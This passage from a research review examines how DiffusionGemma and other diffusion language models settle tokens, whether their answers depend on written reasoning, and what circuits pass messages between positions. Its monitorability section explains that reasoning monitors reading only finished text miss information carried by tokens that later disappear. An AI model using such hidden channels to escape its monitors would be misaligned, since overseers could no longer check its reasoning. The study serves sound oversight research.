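The sampler can also contribute. *SetCommit* (2026) points out that a sampler that ranks positions separately by confidence may commit several in a short span even though they still depend strongly on unresolved neighbours. This can't be the whole explanation in DiffusionGemma, because an answer stays locked in only if the network keeps predicting it.

### A digit that disappears

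Engels and colleagues also gave DiffusionGemma a Fibonacci-like sequence to continue and told it to write "Gold" instead of 3 wherever a number ended in that digit. The task is awkward because later terms depend on the digit that "Gold" replaces. Gemini 2.5 Pro can't do it without written reasoning.

DiffusionGemma sometimes succeeded, often by writing the 3 first and replacing it with "Gold" once the following terms had settled. In other runs, "Gold" rose only to second or third place and never replaced the digit. The researchers suggest that lock-in may also explain these failures.

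They describe the 3 as causally necessary for the later terms. The timing is consistent with this, but they didn't intervene, so the network might have computed those terms from its hidden vectors without using the displayed 3. A simple test is to change the digit while it is visible. If they are right, changing 13 to 14 in the sequence 5, 8, 13, 21, 34 should turn 21 into 22 and 34 into 36. The analyst would have to change both the token and the self-conditioning vector and hold them fixed, since otherwise the 3 may return.

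If the later terms do follow the changed digit, then an essential message passed through a token that does not appear in the finished text.

### Does the answer wait for the reasoning?

The follow-up study tested more directly whether DiffusionGemma uses its written reasoning. The researchers replaced a fraction of the reasoning tokens with random ones, kept these fixed at every step, and counted how often the answer changed. For comparison, they kept the model's own reasoning fixed. They also recorded the step after which each answer stopped changing, using the median of five runs. The problems included trick questions, counting, hard arithmetic and multi-stage calculations.

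Answers that depended more on the reasoning tended to settle later and to belong to problems that three language models had rated as harder. The positions of answers that hardly depended on the reasoning became certain before the reasoning did, while heavily dependent answers became certain only afterward.

This is the best available evidence that messages pass from the reasoning to the answer in DiffusionGemma, because it combines an intervention with the order of events, but it is still fairly coarse. Random tokens remove information without supplying other reasoning, so a changed answer may only mean that the noise disrupted the run. The correlation also mixes several kinds of problem, and difficulty could explain part of it. If the answer stays the same despite the noise, the network may still have worked it out in its hidden vectors rather than guessing and adding an explanation afterwards.

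Masked diffusion models provide similar but weaker evidence. In *Probing Functional Correctness in Diffusion Language Models*, Chiu and Liu (2026) trained linear classifiers on the hidden states of LLaDA and Dream to predict whether the finished output would be correct. They measured success by AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen correct run above a randomly chosen wrong one. On school mathematics, the AUC rose from about 0.7 at the first step to about 0.8 at the last. On JSON, a structured data format, it was already about 0.8 at the first step and rose only slightly.

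The first-step signal mostly reflects how hard the prompt is, since a classifier trained on an autoregressive model's representations of the same prompts did about as well on most tasks. The later rise shows that information about success builds up during a run, but some of the rise may come from the classifiers having more finished text to use. The classifiers also don't show which positions supplied the information.

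### The order in which tokens settle

The order in which the sampler accepts tokens should offer clues about whether some parts of the text depend on others being settled first. Asaria and colleagues measured this order in 600 DiffusionGemma responses, using the first step at which the sampler accepted each token. They compared it with token position using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if tokens settle strictly from left to right and 0 if order and position are unrelated.

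| Task | Kendall's τ | Token pairs first accepted together |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 0.51 | 28% |
| Completing code | 0.43 | 49% |
| Writing code from a description | 0.60 | 19% |
| Short factual answers | 0.46 | 50% |
| Open-ended instructions | 0.50 | 11% |
| JSON | −0.04 | 72% |

Most tasks have a moderate left-to-right tendency, while JSON has essentially none. The measured tendency depends on group size. In the mathematics responses, τ rose from 0.59 for groups of four tokens to 0.91 for groups of 64, because larger groups hide more of the disorder inside them. Including the padding would have given a τ of about −0.9, since the sampler accepts the padding at the end first, which fits the early prediction of length.

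A moderate τ is also compatible with the model following a different order on some tasks. In many coding prompts, Engels and colleagues saw the model settle the function's name and main loop before the variables and comments that appear above the loop. The follow-up study likewise found that the order follows the logical direction of a task, with some bias towards left to right.

But the order in which the sampler accepts tokens doesn't show which positions influenced which, and Asaria and colleagues avoid reading it as a mechanism. If the sampler first accepts a reasoning position's token at step 6, that position's self-conditioning vector could still have influenced an answer that settled at step 5.

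Asaria and colleagues also found that accepted tokens had an average entropy of 0.002 to 0.012 nats. They conclude that the model commits well below its limit of 0.1 nats. But the limit applies to the sum over accepted positions, and in the mathematics responses the sampler accepted about 25 tokens at a time. At an average of 0.004 nats, 25 tokens would reach the limit.

The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* compares two prompts that use the same rule, in which a digit is 1 if two other digits differ and 0 if they match. When each digit depended on the two digits the model had just written, it needed seven steps and worked roughly from left to right. When each digit depended on digits given in the prompt, it needed four steps. Google attributes the difference to the chain of dependencies.

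However, the first sequence starts with 0 and 1 and then repeats 011 forever, so the model could have copied the pattern. A better test would make each digit depend on the digits two and five places back, because that sequence repeats only every 31 digits. The researchers would also need many sequences of each kind, since this comparison has only one.

### Messages inside one step

None of these logs record what passes between positions during a single run of the network. Catruna and Radoi (2026), in *Induction in Both Directions*, traced one such exchange in small masked diffusion models. The task was induction, which means finding where the surrounding text also appears, earlier or later, and copying the missing token from there. If X A Y appears in one place and X [mask] Y in another, the model should fill the mask with A.

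The models had only attention layers, and the exchange took two of them:

1. In the first layer, one attention head copies information from each position's left neighbour and another copies it from the right neighbour. The mask and the A now both hold a record of having X on the left and Y on the right.
2. In the second layer, other heads compare the record at the mask with the records elsewhere. They find the match at A and raise A's probability at the mask.

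The circuit worked equally well whether the copy came before or after the mask. With two layers, repetition raised the correct token's log-probability by about 4.1 nats in both cases, but with one layer it made almost no difference.

Catruna and Radoi tested the account by disabling heads, which gives much stronger evidence than a matching attention map. To disable a head, they replaced its output with its average over prompts without repetition. In the two-layer models they used for this analysis, the normal gain was 3.5 to 3.9 nats, and disabling either neighbour head removed about 2 nats. They also built prompts in which the left and right neighbours pointed to different answers. The model gave the two answers nearly equal probability, and disabling one neighbour head shifted the prediction towards the answer that the other head supported.

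The gain was 2.2 nats with only the left context visible and 4.4 with both sides visible. The log-probabilities roughly add, as they would if the model multiplied independent evidence from the two sides the way belief propagation does. But attention heads add their outputs to a shared state anyway, so this is only weak support for belief propagation.

The same models also passed a much less specific message between positions: how much of the sequence was masked. After the first layer, a linear probe at a single position could estimate this fraction. When Catruna and Radoi copied the signal from a heavily masked run into a lightly masked one, the prediction became less certain, closing about 40% of the difference between the runs. An influence map of such a model could therefore show faint links between all positions, simply because every mask contributes to this estimate.

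We don't know whether DiffusionGemma has the same circuit. Catruna and Radoi tested on sequences of random tokens, not natural text, and they note that models trained on random tokens may learn a different circuit.

In larger models, the layers that matter may depend on the task. Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared Dream with Qwen2.5, the autoregressive model that Dream's developers adapted to build it. They used gradients to estimate which connections contributed most to correct answers. On Countdown, the arithmetic puzzle, the average depth of these connections moved from layer 16.5 in Qwen2.5 to 4.8 in Dream. On a task that a model could solve from the start of the sentence alone, the average moved slightly deeper, from 17.5 to 20.4.

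A second pair of models showed the same pattern. The comparison covers only problems that both models in a pair solved, about a fifth of the Countdown set. The pattern suggests that an analyst who expects messages from later text should record early layers as well as late ones.

### A proposal for the square-number example

The following experiment, which nobody has reported running, would test whether the model corrects 9 to 8 by reading its own written reasoning.

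The state to save at step 4, when the answer is still 9, consists of the canvas, the self-conditioning vectors, the stored prompt, the step number and the random seed.

The squares strictly between 400 and 800 run from 21² = 441 to 28² = 784. In the proposed graph, the prompt influences the positions that contain these two endpoints, and those positions influence the answer, perhaps through a sentence that gives the count. In the rival graph, the prompt influences the answer directly and the reasoning has no effect.

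**Candidate rule.** The answer is the larger root minus the smaller root, plus one, which here gives 28 − 21 + 1 = 8. In terms of beliefs,

b(answer = n) = Σ b(smaller root = l) · b(larger root = u),

where the sum is over all l and u with u − l + 1 = n. This assumes that the beliefs about the two roots are independent. The early 9 is the count that results from including 400, which is 20². So if the model gives the smaller root a 60% chance of being 20 and a 40% chance of being 21, and is sure of 28, the rule predicts 60% for 9 and 40% for 8.

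The intervention replaces the original reasoning with reasoning from another run, which counts the squares between 500 and 800, where the smallest is 23² = 529 and the count is 6. It leaves out any sentence that states the total. It replaces both the tokens and the self-conditioning vectors and holds them fixed for the rest of the original run, because otherwise the model would probably change the reasoning back to 441 to match the prompt. It does not overwrite the prompt or the answer. Since 6 and 8 each have one digit, the answer can change without shifting the words after it.

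The control does the same with reasoning about the original range, taken from a run with a different random seed. This disturbs the model in the same way but should still lead to 8.

| Final answer with the 500–800 reasoning | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| 6 | The answer follows the written endpoints |
| 8 | The answer comes from the prompt |
| 9 | The answer had already locked in, so repeat from an earlier step |
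| Anything else | The intervention probably disrupted the run |

The account is refuted if the answer settles on 8 about as often with the 500–800 reasoning as with the control. If the answer often settles on 6, the analyst can test the rule more precisely by changing only the endpoint beliefs in the self-conditioning vectors, for example to 50% each for 21 and 23. The rule then predicts equal probabilities for 8 and 6 at the next step.

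Two further runs would fill in the graph. The first would fix a sentence that states a count of 8 and change the endpoints. If the answer still moves to 6, the endpoints influence it directly. The second would fix the answer at 9 and let the reasoning change. If the reasoning starts to include 20² = 400, the answer also influences the reasoning, which is the feedback that could cause lock-in.

One prompt isn't enough, because the model may have memorized this particular count. The analyst should test a few dozen ranges with single-digit answers, using half of them to choose the step and positions and reporting results on the other half.

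### Monitorability compared with Gemma 4

Engels and colleagues also asked whether DiffusionGemma's unusual reasoning makes it harder to monitor. They used tests that Guan and colleagues published in 2025, in which a monitor reads a model's reasoning and answer and tries to infer something about the model's behaviour. In some tests, the researchers add a hint to a question and see whether the monitor can tell that the hint affected the answer. In others, every solution needs a particular theorem, and the monitor looks for evidence that the model used it.

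DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 scored similarly, but the comparison covers only six of the twelve datasets. In five of the others, the hint or other change affected at least one model too little for the test to work. In the remaining dataset, which tests whether a model falsely claims to have read a missing chart, DiffusionGemma never did so.

DiffusionGemma also wrote less reasoning than Gemma 4 on every test. Guan and colleagues found that longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor, so writing less probably put DiffusionGemma at a disadvantage and can't explain why it did as well as Gemma 4.

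The main limitation is that most responses covered many canvases. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, DiffusionGemma's responses with reasoning average 5,647 tokens, or about 22 canvases. Because the model is autoregressive between canvases, long chains of reasoning have to appear in the text. All of the case studies above concern what happens within one canvas. DiffusionGemma could be much harder to monitor on problems that it solves in fewer than 256 tokens, and Engels and colleagues recommend designing tests for this.

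The monitors also received only the finished text, so they would have missed the 3 in the "Gold" example. Engels and colleagues suggest giving monitors the top predictions from intermediate steps too. For a canvas that takes 12 steps, including even one prediction per position at each step would make the text 12 times as long, though removing repeated predictions would shorten it.

### How often these behaviours occur

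Nobody has measured how often most of these behaviours occur, and Engels and colleagues list this as an open problem, along with which features of a prompt trigger them. They report that settling the structure of code first is a recurring pattern and that smearing is frequent for punctuation and line breaks. They give examples but no rates for corrected answers, the "Gold" replacement and lock-in. The palindrome comes from a search for prompts on which a runner-up matters, so it isn't evidence of how common such cases are.

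Asaria and colleagues come closest to a count. In 380 of their 600 responses, the sampler withdrew at least one token it had accepted earlier. It made 4,524 withdrawals in total, an average of 7.5 per response, but the median was only 2, so a minority of responses account for most of them. Many withdrawals may be unimportant, because the same token can return at the next step.

It would be useful to count how often the top prediction at the answer position changes after first reaching high confidence, and whether each change makes the answer right or wrong. This needs only an ordinary set of questions with known answers, the logged predictions, and a way to find the answer in the text. The results would give the rates of correction, harmful revision and lock-in, and enough examples of each to test whether the written reasoning causes them.
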